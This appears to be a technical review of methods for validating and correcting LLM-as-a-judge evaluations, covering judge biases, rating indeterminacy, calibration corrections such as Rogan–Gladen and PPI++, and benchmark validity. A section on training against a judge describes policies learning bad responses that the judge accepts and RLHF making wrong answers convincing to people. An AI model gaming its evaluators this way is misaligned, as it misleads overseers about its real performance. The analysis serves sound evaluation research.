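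Swapping the order of the two answers reveals inconsistencies that repeating the same comparison misses. In the 21-judge study, the swap changed an average of 10% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench. It changed 13% of GPT-4o mini's verdicts on MT-Bench and 38% on JudgeBench, compared with 4% and 2% of Claude Opus 4.6's.

Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias. The correlation between the difference in length and the judge's verdict was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. This is surprisingly low, since longer answers are sometimes better and even a fair judge might choose them slightly more often. The measure doesn't hold quality constant, so it can't show how a judge would treat a padded version of the same answer. The researchers used a single rubric and warn against concluding that length bias has disappeared elsewhere.

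They recommend five checks before anyone deploys a judge:

1. Report kappa or Krippendorff's alpha next to raw agreement, and treat the corrected figure as the main result.
2. Show every pair in both orders and report the position bias.
3. Repeat the evaluation at least three times at temperature 0, without reusing stored answers.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one on correctness.
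5. If test–retest reliability is above 0.95, confirm that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The first check works only if both figures cover the same comparisons, including ties. The cut-offs in the fifth check are rules of thumb, and they would not flag DeepSeek V3.2, even though its position bias of 0.094 means that one position won about 59% of the time. The list also gives no minimum kappa, so a developer who completes all five checks must still decide whether the judge is good enough to use.

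### Items with more than one reasonable verdict

Kappa counts every difference between a judge and a person as a disagreement, but sometimes both verdicts are reasonable. A comment might be toxic if it is sincere but harmless if it is a joke, and the rater may have no way to tell which it is. Or the instructions might not define "toxic". *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy. It differs from ordinary disagreement because a single rater may find more than one verdict acceptable.

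Most rating tasks force a choice, which hides the cases where people would accept either verdict. Suppose people clearly prefer A's response in 40 of 100 comparisons and B's in 30, and would accept either verdict in the other 30. If they split those 30 evenly when forced to choose, A wins 55% of comparisons. A judge that would accept the same verdicts but always picks A in those 30 gives A 70%. The judge and the people then disagree on 15 comparisons, even though they would accept the same verdicts in all 100.

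More votes of the same kind wouldn't reveal the problem, because people who firmly preferred A in 55 comparisons and B in 45 would produce the same 55% win rate. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices identify the underlying views only if the task has an option for every combination of acceptable verdicts. With two possible verdicts, that means adding a third option, "either is reasonable", and telling raters when to use it. An ordinary tie option may not be enough, because some raters will use it only for answers they consider equally good.

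They propose instead asking each rater for a response set, meaning every verdict that could reasonably apply. If 30% of raters mark only "toxic", 40% mark only "not toxic" and 30% mark both, then 60% consider "toxic" reasonable and 70% consider "not toxic" reasonable. The judge answers the same question several times to produce its own percentages. The judge's error is the squared difference between its percentages and the raters', averaged over all items. Whoever uses the judge can then decide how to treat doubtful cases. For example, a moderator might hide any comment that a substantial share of people think could reasonably be called toxic.

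The team tested this on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models as judges. They used each of several agreement measures to choose a judge, then checked how well that judge decided which outputs to block and estimated how many outputs had some property. For pairwise comparisons, that estimate amounts to a win rate. Judges chosen by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those chosen with response sets.

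In an earlier version of the paper, the ranking of eight judges depended on how their agreement with people was measured. On a toxicity task, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first by forced-choice agreement and Mistral Small ranked second to last. With response sets, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's blocking decisions were 30% less consistent with people's. In another task, choosing the wrong judge added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

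The 31% is the largest loss the team found, and it depends partly on simulation. The datasets contained people's forced choices but no response sets, so the researchers modelled the response sets, varying how often someone who had picked the negative verdict would also have accepted the positive one. They could estimate this rate directly for the judges, and for the fluency of summaries it ranged from 10% to 53% depending on the judge. People's actual rate may be closer to some judges' rates than to others'. When the assumed rate for people was below about 20% to 30%, a measure that compared the full spread of forced choices did nearly as well as one that used response sets.

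Developers who already have forced-choice data don't need to collect it all again. In the experiments, collecting both forced-choice ratings and response sets on 100 items was enough to estimate how people convert one into the other. Judges chosen with this estimate did almost as well as those chosen with full response sets. The estimate assumes that people resolve doubtful items in the same way throughout a task. That may not be true if some items are doubtful because of missing context and others because of vague instructions.

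### The effect of the rating scale

When raters give scores instead of choosing between responses, their agreement with a judge also depends on the scale. Li and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six LLM judges score every item on each of three scales, with decimals allowed. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, which is 1 when scores are identical. Unlike an ordinary correlation, it falls if a judge ranks the items as the humans do but scores them all higher.

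| | 0 to 5 | 0 to 10 | 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| The 25 MT-Bench items | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

On average, the 0–5 scale did best and the 0–10 scale worst, but the 0–10 scale did best on MT-Bench. With 25 items per benchmark, these differences are too uncertain to make any one scale the standard. The drop from the first row to the second is much larger than the differences between scales. The full set mixes tasks such as spotting toxic text, where most judges and people can easily tell high scores from low ones, with open-ended answers, where they often can't. A developer who validated a judge on the full set would greatly overestimate its agreement with people on chatbot answers.

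The average error would have been misleading too. The judges' average score for an MT-Bench item differed from the students' by 8.5% of the 0-to-5 scale. This was the smallest error on any of the six benchmarks, but MT-Bench also had the lowest intraclass correlation. Judges' scores can be close to human scores on average and still give little information about which answers are better.

The judges weren't fully consistent with themselves across scales either. After the researchers converted all scores to a common range, the average judge's scores for the same MT-Bench answers had an intraclass correlation of about 0.74 across the three scales, compared with about 0.95 for toxicity. Results from two studies with different scales may therefore not be comparable, even with the same judge and rubric.

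### As good as one more rater

None of these measures has a natural pass mark. If experts agree with each other only 66% of the time, it would be unreasonable to demand 90% from a judge. The alternative annotator test, by Calderon and colleagues, uses the raters themselves as the standard. It needs at least three people and typically 50 to 100 items, and it works as follows:

1. Set one rater aside. For each item, measure how well the judge matches the remaining raters, and how well the excluded rater matches them.
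2. Find the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the excluded rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the judge. Items on which they do equally well count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus a margin. The margin is 20 points for experts, 15 for skilled raters and 10 for crowd workers.
4. Repeat for every rater, with a correction for running several tests.
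5. Accept the judge if it beats at least half of the raters.

The margin reflects the lower cost of a judge, so a judge can pass while doing slightly worse than people. The decision to replace people therefore depends partly on what the developer thinks their labour is worth. Suppose that on 100 items the judge does at least as well as each of three raters 75% of the time, and each rater does at least as well as the judge 80% of the time. The judge passes if the raters are experts but fails if they are crowd workers, because the margin for crowd workers is ten points and a five-point deficit is too close to that to be statistically convincing.

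Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. On the MT-Bench sample, none of the six beat any of the three experts when given only the instructions, although GPT-4o matched the majority verdict 68% of the time. This seems to contradict the 2023 conclusion that GPT-4 agrees with people as well as they agree with each other, but there may have been too little data to show that a judge is as good as an expert. The sample had 120 items and only about two ratings for each, so the excluded expert and the judge were usually compared with a single other person. Failing under those conditions doesn't show that a judge is worse than an expert.

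The test also works best when the same few people rate many items, which rules out much preference data. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human ratings for each item, replaces one at random with the judge's, and compares agreement before and after the replacement. This is repeated with resampled items, and the judge passes if disagreement rises by less than 10% in at least 95% of the repetitions. On MultiPref, a dataset of preferences between chatbot answers, human agreement was 0.28 on Krippendorff's alpha. Disagreement was therefore 0.72, and a 10% rise would bring it to about 0.79, so a judge could lower agreement to about 0.21 and still be acceptable.

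Across 20 datasets, 18 recent models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset (35%). The figure rose to 47% when each judge used whichever prompt worked best, though some of that increase may be luck, because the prompts were chosen and scored on the same data. Results varied widely by task, with every judge passing on one set of restaurant reviews and none passing on a test of persuasiveness.

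One dataset, of labelled photographs, had known correct answers. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed, while none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

Passing the test means little when human raters barely agree with each other. In simulations, a judge that answered at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1, but never when it was above 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. Agreement was lower than that in most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs, which included images, video and speech.

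### When the raters are the wrong people to match

Both versions of the test compare a judge with the particular people who supplied the ratings. With only three raters, adding items makes the comparison with those three more precise but doesn't show how the judge would compare with a fourth. The scores from Tiwari's nine raters, for example, correlated with each other at 0.967 on average, far above what most studies of chatbot answers find, so another nine people might well have agreed less.

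Inexpert raters can make a good judge look bad. Suppose raters pick the correct one of two answers 80% of the time. A judge that is always right would agree with them 80% of the time, while one that repeated all their mistakes would agree 100%. Asking more people doesn't help if they all find the same wrong answer convincing. For questions with a correct answer, labels based on correctness are a better test, as Llama's fall from 5th place to 20th suggests.

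For questions of taste, the judge is supposed to match the raters' views, so the check can mislead if the raters are unrepresentative. Calderon and colleagues prove that for tasks with fixed categories, a judge that always gives the raters' majority verdict scores perfectly on their measure for comparing judges. If most of the raters belong to one group, that judge may never side with anyone else. Omar and colleagues simulated a pool of raters in which a larger and a smaller group held different views. A judge that followed the larger group usually passed, while one that followed the smaller group rarely did when the larger group dominated the pool.

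One proposal is to run the test separately within each group that matters and require the judge to pass in all of them. That takes at least three ratings per item from every group, so 100 items and four groups would need at least 1,200 ratings. It also requires knowing which group each rater belongs to, and it can't measure a judge's agreement with a group that has no raters in the pool.

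## Correcting judge scores with a human-labelled sample

A developer can still use the scores of a judge that disagrees with people by correcting them. People label some of the responses that the judge has scored, and these responses form the calibration sample. The developer uses the sample to estimate how often the judge errs in each direction, then adjusts the published score.

### How a judge's errors shift the score

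Suppose a judge marks each response as good or bad. Its sensitivity, $q_1$, is the share of good responses that it accepts, and its specificity, $q_0$, is the share of bad responses that it rejects. If a share $\theta$ of a model's responses is good, the judge accepts

$$p=\theta q_1+(1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

The first term covers the good responses that the judge accepts, and the second covers the bad ones it accepts. The formula also works for win rates, where a "good" response is one that people prefer to the other model's.

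If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and half of a model's 1,000 responses are good, the judge accepts 450 of the 500 good responses and 150 of the 500 bad ones. The raw score is therefore 60%, ten points above the true 50%.

Rearranging the formula gives

$$p=(1-q_0)+J\theta,\qquad J=q_0+q_1-1$$

$J$ is Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that accepts good and bad responses equally often. This judge has a J of 0.6 and gives 30% to a model with no good responses and 90% to a model with only good ones. It overrates models whose true rate of good responses is below 75% and underrates those above. Two models whose true rates are 10 points apart appear 6 points apart.

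### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving for $\theta$ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests, and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend for LLM judges:

$$\hat\theta=\frac{\hat p-(1-\hat q_0)}{\hat J}=\frac{0.60-0.30}{0.60}=0.50$$

The hats mark estimates. The developer gets $\hat p$ from the judge's verdicts on all the responses, and the two error rates from the calibration sample. Uncertainty in all three affects the result, whose variance is approximately

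$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left[\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+(1-\theta)^2\frac{q_0(1-q_0)}{m_0}+\theta^2\frac{q_1(1-q_1)}{m_1}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of responses that only the judge has scored, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of bad and good responses in the calibration sample. Judge verdicts are cheap, so a developer can make the first term almost vanish. Only more human labels reduce the other two, and dividing by $J^2$ magnifies whatever is left.

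With 100 good and 100 bad labelled responses, the 95% margin in the example is about 9 points either way. With 50 labels in total, it would be about 18 points, and reducing it to 5 points would take about 640 labels. Lee and colleagues say about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide from end to end, but their example has a raw score of 30%, which this judge would give to a model with no good responses, and the interval can't extend below zero.

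A developer could also ignore the judge and use 200 labels to measure the model directly. The margin of error would then be 6.9 points, compared with 9 for the corrected score. Lee and colleagues work out when the correction does better than direct measurement. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 85%, even with unlimited judge verdicts. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was accurate enough, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, where the task was easier.

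### Starting from the human average

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses the labels only to learn about the judge. Labels on a model's own responses also show directly how good that model is, and prediction-powered inference uses this information. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, developed the version that most of this literature now uses:

$$\hat\theta=\bar Y_{\text{cal}}+\lambda\,(\hat p_{\text{all}}-\hat p_{\text{cal}})$$

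Here $\bar Y_{\text{cal}}$ is the share of calibration responses that people accept, $\hat p_{\text{cal}}$ is the share of the same responses that the judge accepts, and $\hat p_{\text{all}}$ is the share it accepts of the many responses without human labels. Suppose people accept 52% of 200 labelled responses, while the judge accepts 62% of them but only 60% of the rest. The labelled responses were probably slightly better than usual, so the estimate should be a little below 52%. With $\lambda=0.625$, it is 0.52 + 0.625 × (0.60 − 0.62), or about 50.8%.

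The weight $\lambda$ sets how far to trust the judge. The value that minimises the variance is

$$\lambda^*=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(Y,\hat Y)}{(1+m/n)\operatorname{Var}(\hat Y)}$$

where $Y$ is the human label, $\hat Y$ is the judge's verdict and $m$ is the size of the calibration sample. If the verdicts are unrelated to the labels, $\lambda^*$ is zero and the estimate is simply the human average. An earlier version of the method fixed $\lambda$ at 1, and a poor judge could then make the estimate worse than the labels alone.

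Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even the earlier version has smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen whenever the judge is imperfect, provided the calibration sample is random and reasonably large. They also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. They used a tenth of each set of votes, or 41 to 49 votes, as the calibration sample. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points with Rogan–Gladen.

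The judges added little to the PPI++ result, because 41 to 49 votes alone would give an interval of roughly 24 to 26 points. Their contribution was small because they were weak, with a Youden's J of only 0.14 to 0.46 in this experiment. PPI++ did avoid the damage that a weak judge does to the other correction.

### What each method assumes

The table compares the methods when the judge has a J of 0.6, the model is good half the time, and judge verdicts are unlimited.

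| Method | What must be true | Can the labels come from another model's responses? | 95% margin with 200 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | The labelled responses are a random sample of the model's responses | No | 6.9 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | The judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on labelled and unlabelled responses | Yes, if the error rates are the same | 8.9 points |
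| PPI++ | The labelled responses are a random sample of the model's responses | No | 5.5 points |

The third column shows Rogan–Gladen's advantage when the calibration sample comes from a different model. Suppose that model is better than the one under test. People accept 75% of its responses, and the judge happens to accept 75% too. If the model under test has a raw score of 60%, PPI++ would return about 66% and Rogan–Gladen would return the correct 50%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations and argue that Rogan–Gladen suits real evaluations, where the human labels are often older than the responses under test.

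That argument assumes the judge treats both models' responses alike. Lee and colleagues justify this by noting that developers use the same judge and prompt for both. But a judge's mistakes also depend on the responses it reads, so it may accept bad answers more often from a fluent model than from a clumsy one.

### Sharing a correction between models

Reusing one set of labels for several models is tempting because it saves so much work. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, examined what happens when the judge's error rates differ between the models. If both models get the same correction, $\hat q_0$ cancels from the difference between them, leaving

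$$\hat\theta_B-\hat\theta_A=\frac{\hat p_B-\hat p_A}{\hat J}$$

As long as J is positive, applying the same correction to every model widens the gaps between their scores but cannot change their order. A leaderboard corrected this way would therefore keep any ranking mistakes the uncorrected judge made.

Fiedler tested this on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice exam MMLU. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered the questions, and a judge read their reasoning with the final answer removed and decided whether it led to the correct option. The true labels came from the answer key. Fiedler used a third of the questions for calibration and based the shared correction on labels from Qwen's responses only. The results below, with Mistral Large as judge, are in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets. A positive number means that Gemma did better.

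| Estimate of Gemma's lead | Biology | Maths |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared labels | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the raw scores ranked the wrong model first by 13 points, and the shared correction widened that gap to 33. The judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen's responses and 0.09 for Gemma's, and dividing the raw gap of −12.7 by 0.38 gives roughly the −33 in the table. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful.

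PPI++ identified the right winner with the same number of labels as the shared correction, but it overstated Gemma's lead, and its interval did not contain the true value. The judge's J for Gemma was 0.09, so its scores gave almost no information about Gemma. The PPI++ estimate was therefore close to Gemma's score on the labelled questions, where Gemma evidently did better than on the rest.

In simulations with a true gap of 5 points between two models, Fiedler gave the judge a J of 0.3 for one model and gradually raised it for the other. By the time the second J reached 0.6, the shared correction was more biased than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. PPI++ with separate labels stayed fairly accurate throughout.

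Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, along with the difference $\Delta J$ and its interval. An interval that excludes zero is a clear warning against sharing a correction between models, as in biology, where it ran from −0.46 to −0.13. An interval that includes zero does not establish that sharing is safe. In maths, the interval for $\Delta J$ ran from −0.25 to 0.02, yet the interval from the shared correction still excluded the true difference.

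$\Delta J$ can be zero even when sharing is unsafe, because a rise in sensitivity can offset a fall in specificity. Suppose the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7 on one model's responses, and 1.0 and 0.6 on another's. J is 0.6 for both. If half of each model's responses are good, the raw scores are 60% and 70%, and a correction based on the first model gives 50% and 67%. A developer should therefore compare sensitivity and specificity separately. Comparing either these rates or J requires labels for both models' responses, which removes most of the reduction in labelling that sharing was meant to provide.

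### Why training makes an old correction fail

The problem is worse when one of the two models is a policy trained against the judge, because training favours bad responses that the judge accepts. Suppose training doesn't improve the policy but lowers the judge's specificity on the policy's responses from 0.7 to 0.4, while sensitivity stays at 0.9.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
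| Responses that are good | 50% | 50% |
| Raw judge score | 60% | 75% |
| Score corrected with the old labels | 50% | 75% |
| Score corrected with new labels | 50% | 50% |

The raw score after training is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.75. The old correction turns this into (0.75 − 0.30)/0.60, which is also 0.75. The raw scores show a false gain of 15 points. The correction divides that gain by a J of 0.6, which increases the error to 25 points.

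The developer has to collect new labels on a random sample of responses from each version of the trained policy whose score they want to correct. Running the judge again on the old labelled responses wouldn't expose the problem, because those responses haven't changed and the judge would still reject 70% of the bad ones.

New labels also give less precise estimates than before, because J has fallen to 0.3. With 200 labels, the margin of error grows from 9 points to 19 for Rogan–Gladen, but only from 5.5 to 6.5 for PPI++, close to the 6.9 that the labels would give without a judge. PPI++ is still precise enough to expose the false gain. If 200 responses from each version have labels, the margin on the difference between the two PPI++ estimates is about 8.5 points, so a true gain of zero should rarely look like a gain of 15.

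The drop to 0.4 is invented, but error rates do shift this much between real models. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026) studied 35 coding agents that tried to fix 250 real software bugs, and used the software's own tests to determine which fixes worked. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, accepted 2% of failed fixes from one agent and 69% from another. All three judges in the main analysis tended to accept failed fixes more often when they came from more capable agents, even among attempts at the same bug.

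Li then compared 20 pairs of successive versions. On average, the change in success rate estimated from raw judge scores was off by 3.8 points. Correcting the new version's score with the old version's error rates raised the average error to 19.5 points. Some of that increase comes from sampling noise, which a low J also magnifies. One update to an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 lowered its real success rate by 0.4 points, but GPT-6 Sol scored it as a gain of 9.6 points.

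The agents in this study had not been trained against these judges, so it doesn't measure the effect of optimisation. It shows that a correction can go out of date even without such training, because the next version of an agent writes more convincing failures.

### How many labels a judge can save

If every version needs new labels, the remaining question is how many fewer it needs because of the judge. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that no unbiased method can multiply the value of the human labels by more than

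$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. In the running example $\rho^2$ is 0.375, so 200 labels are worth 320 with the judge's help, however many verdicts it adds.

Their main result concerns a judge that is right about a model's responses no more often than the model itself is right. Such a judge can at most double the value of the labels. One way to see why is to write the squared correlation as a product:

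$$\rho^2=J\times\big[P(\text{bad}\mid\text{judge rejects})-P(\text{bad}\mid\text{judge accepts})\big]$$

A judge that accepted every response would be right exactly as often as the model is. A judge that is no more accurate than that rejects at least as many good responses as bad ones. At most half of its rejections are correct, so the bracket is at most one half. Since J is at most 1, $\rho^2$ is at most one half and the multiplier is at most 2.

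The usual saving is smaller still. Suppose 900 of a model's 1,000 responses are good, and a judge agrees with people on 85% of the 1,000. The judge correctly rejects 60 of the 100 bad responses but also rejects 110 good ones. J is then 0.48, the bracket is 0.30 and $\rho^2$ is 0.15, so 100 human labels combined with the judge's scores give only about as much precision as 117 human labels alone.

In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench with yes-or-no verdicts, Dorner and colleagues found savings above a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Having the judge output its confidence as a probability helped a little. They also list cases where the limit may not apply, such as when the judge's task is much easier than the model's or when a developer has enough data to train a specialised evaluator. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises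 from two to four.

The theorem doesn't cover most win rates. A model that wins half its comparisons counts as "right" 50% of the time, and nearly any judge agrees with people more often than that. But the correlation between the judge's scores and the human labels still limits how many labels the judge can replace. When two models are evenly matched and the judge errs equally in both directions, a judge with 70% agreement makes an estimate from 100 human labels as precise as one from 119 labels without the judge. With 85% agreement, the equivalent is 196 labels.

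Judge scores usually reduce the number of labels needed by less when comparing two versions of a system than when scoring one version, as Li shows in an extension of this work. The two versions tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, and only the tasks where their results differ help distinguish them. In a study of four web agents, adding judges had the same effect as multiplying the number of labels by 1.64 on average when estimating one agent's success rate, and by 1.30 when estimating the difference between two agents. For the coding agents, with 80 labelled tasks, adding the judge made the interval only 5% narrower, about the same as labelling nine more tasks.

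### When the human labels are wrong

All of these corrections treat the human labels as the truth. Lee and colleagues assume that people don't disagree, or that some agreed procedure settles their disagreements. *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (2025) lists the same kind of assumption among its limitations. A perfect correction therefore closes the judge gap but doesn't narrow the representation gap between the raters and the target population.

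Whether a judge's score counts as an error also depends on the reference used to correct it. In another of Li's tests, a judge reversed a nine-point gap between two customer-service agents because it penalised a procedural habit that the benchmark's reward ignored. Correcting the judge to match the reward would remove that penalty, whether or not customers would also have objected to the habit.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) avoids the need for trusted labels by combining several imperfect measurements of each item and estimating their error rates from the pattern of agreement. The method assumes that the errors are independent after accounting for features of the item, such as its difficulty. This is a strong assumption for LLM judges, which often make the same mistakes. The paper recommends human labels when they are available and independence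 is doubtful.

Training can also bias new human labels, because RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing to people as well as to judges. Suppose labellers made no mistakes before training but afterwards accept a fifth of the policy's bad responses. If half of the responses are good both before and after training, the labellers will mark 50% as good before and 60% after. A correction that works as intended will then show a 10-point improvement, even though the policy hasn't improved.

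## Testing whether a benchmark measures the alignment it claims

A correction can bring a judge's scores into line with people's labels, but most benchmark publishers also claim that a higher score means a more helpful, honest or harmless model. Even a perfect match with the labels won't make that true if the labels reflect something else. Psychologists had the same problem with tests of intelligence and personality, which nobody can observe directly. They use the term "construct validity" for the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures.

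A benchmark's validity depends on the claim it is used to support as well as on the test itself. Five hundred technical prompts might be enough to show that one model writes better code than another, but not that it is better aligned. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) cites a similar view, that broader claims need stronger evidence.

### Four tests of validity

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of evidence for validity, including these four:

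- Coverage (content validity): the prompts span the whole range of what the benchmark is supposed to measure.
- Agreement (convergent validity): other measures of the same quality rank models in a similar order.
- Separation (discriminant validity): measures of different qualities, such as general knowledge, rank models in a different order.
- Prediction (predictive validity): the score forecasts something outside the benchmark, such as whether users solve their problems.

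Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, give an example of poor coverage from web search. Links between web pages greatly improve search results, but several teams in an early research competition concluded that they didn't, because the competition's tasks didn't resemble the searches people really make. Chatbot benchmarks have similar gaps. According to *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026), 68% of the safety benchmarks in its survey rely on single, isolated exchanges. Such a test would miss a model that refuses a harmful request once but complies when the user keeps arguing.

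Agreement is easier to demonstrate, but it can mislead. Thomas and colleagues point out that two measures may agree because both track some third thing. For example, a score for search results might match users' clicks only because both depend on whether the search terms appear in a page's title, in which case neither would measure relevance.

Prediction avoids this problem if people care about the outcome for its own sake. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which scores on MedQA, a test of medical knowledge, correlated only weakly with models' clinical performance.

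### Agreement and separation across 56 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied the tests of agreement and separation. Two benchmarks for the same quality should rank models similarly, and more similarly than two benchmarks for different qualities. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, excluded eight benchmarks whose rankings they couldn't use, and compared the rankings from the rest.

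Many safety benchmarks did badly on agreement. Those for refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content often had little or no correlation with others of the same kind. Capability benchmarks did badly on separation, since rankings on reasoning tests matched rankings on knowledge tests about as closely as they matched rankings on other reasoning tests.

Some individual benchmarks seemed to measure the wrong quality. In one question from BBQ, a test of social bias, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons poorly. Model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlated more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks, with an average difference in correlation of 0.15.

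When two benchmarks that use LLM judges agree, their shared scoring method may be part of the reason. Desai and colleagues used a regression to predict how similarly any two of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks would rank models. Sharing an LLM-judge format strongly predicted similar rankings (a coefficient of 0.53), but targeting the same quality had no positive effect (−0.06). When the team distinguished three formats instead of two, targeting the same quality did have a positive effect (0.14), though a smaller one than sharing a format (0.28).

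Weak agreement among safety benchmarks doesn't prove they are badly made, because "safety" may cover several unrelated qualities. The team also didn't remove the effect of general ability, which can make models rank similarly on almost any two tests.

### The review of 445 benchmarks

Most benchmark papers don't run these tests. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues searched the proceedings of six leading conferences from 2018 to 2024. GPT-4o mini screened out irrelevant papers, and 29 experts reviewed the remaining 445. The table lists six of the paper's eight recommendations alongside the experts' findings.

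| Recommendation | Finding |
|---|---|
| Define the quality | 78.2% gave a definition, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested |
| Measure only that quality | 21.1% required answers in a structured format such as JSON, which can be hard in itself |
| Use a representative set of tasks | 12.3% used only data that was easy to obtain, and another 27.0% used some |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | 42.6% reused data from existing benchmarks |
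| Compare models statistically | 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | 53.4% presented evidence |

Going by the first row, only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Alignment benchmarks often lacked one, since researchers disagree about what words such as "harmlessness" mean. The remaining two recommendations are to check whether models saw the test questions in training and to examine the answers they get wrong. For instance, if a model fails a reasoning test mostly because it misreads the answer format, its score is weak evidence of how well it reasons.

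These figures describe what authors did and reported, so they can't show how many benchmarks are invalid. One main reviewer coded each paper, and on the 46 papers that two people coded, their chance-corrected agreement was only moderate, at 0.52. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks it covers used an LLM judge, so it offers limited evidence about judge-scored benchmarks.

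### Whether verdicts follow the rubric

A benchmark can have a clear definition and a judge that ignores it. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer and colleagues looked for this in Arena-Hard-Auto, using the five-criterion rubric from the 2024 study of style and a five-point scale for each verdict. If the overall verdict follows from the five criteria, a regression should be able to predict it:

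$$o_i=\beta_0+\sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij}+\varepsilon_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the overall verdict on comparison $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the score on criterion $j$, $\beta_j$ is that criterion's weight, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of the verdict the criteria don't explain. The team also fitted a version with squares and products of the scores, which allows one criterion to change the effect of another, and kept whichever version explained more.

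| Judge | Variance in verdicts that the criteria don't explain |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ 32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ 32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Most pairs of criteria also had a rank correlation above 0.93, which suggests that the judges hardly distinguished between them. Yet after the benchmark's Bradley–Terry step, the criteria explained 99.8% of the variation in the final scores. Feuer and colleagues conclude that this step hides the noise and makes the rankings look more dependable than they are.

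Some of the unexplained variance may be legitimate. The judge is told to consider how much each criterion should count for each task, but the regression uses the same weights for every question. A judge might go entirely by correctness on maths problems and entirely by style on poems. If half the prompts are of each kind and the two scores are unrelated, the regression will leave 50% of the variance unexplained, even though the judge followed its instructions. Adding squares and products of the scores doesn't help, because the regression still has no variable for the type of prompt. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) adds that some criteria are prerequisites for others, which a weighted sum ignores. For example, a judge might rightly reject a dangerous answer however well it reads.

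But changing weights can't explain much if the criteria move together. If correctness and style correlated at 0.93 in the individual verdicts, only 3.5% would be unexplained for the same judge. The two findings are easier to reconcile if the 0.93 is a correlation between models' average scores, like the correlations in the 2024 study. A researcher could settle the question by fitting separate weights for each type of prompt on half the verdicts and using them to predict the other half.

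Missing scores are another possible cause of the highest figures. Software failed to extract 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1's criterion scores in these runs, and the team recorded these failures as "no preference", which can weaken any link between the criterion scores and the overall verdict. GPT-4o mini's failure rate was 0.06%, so missing scores don't explain its 26.2%.

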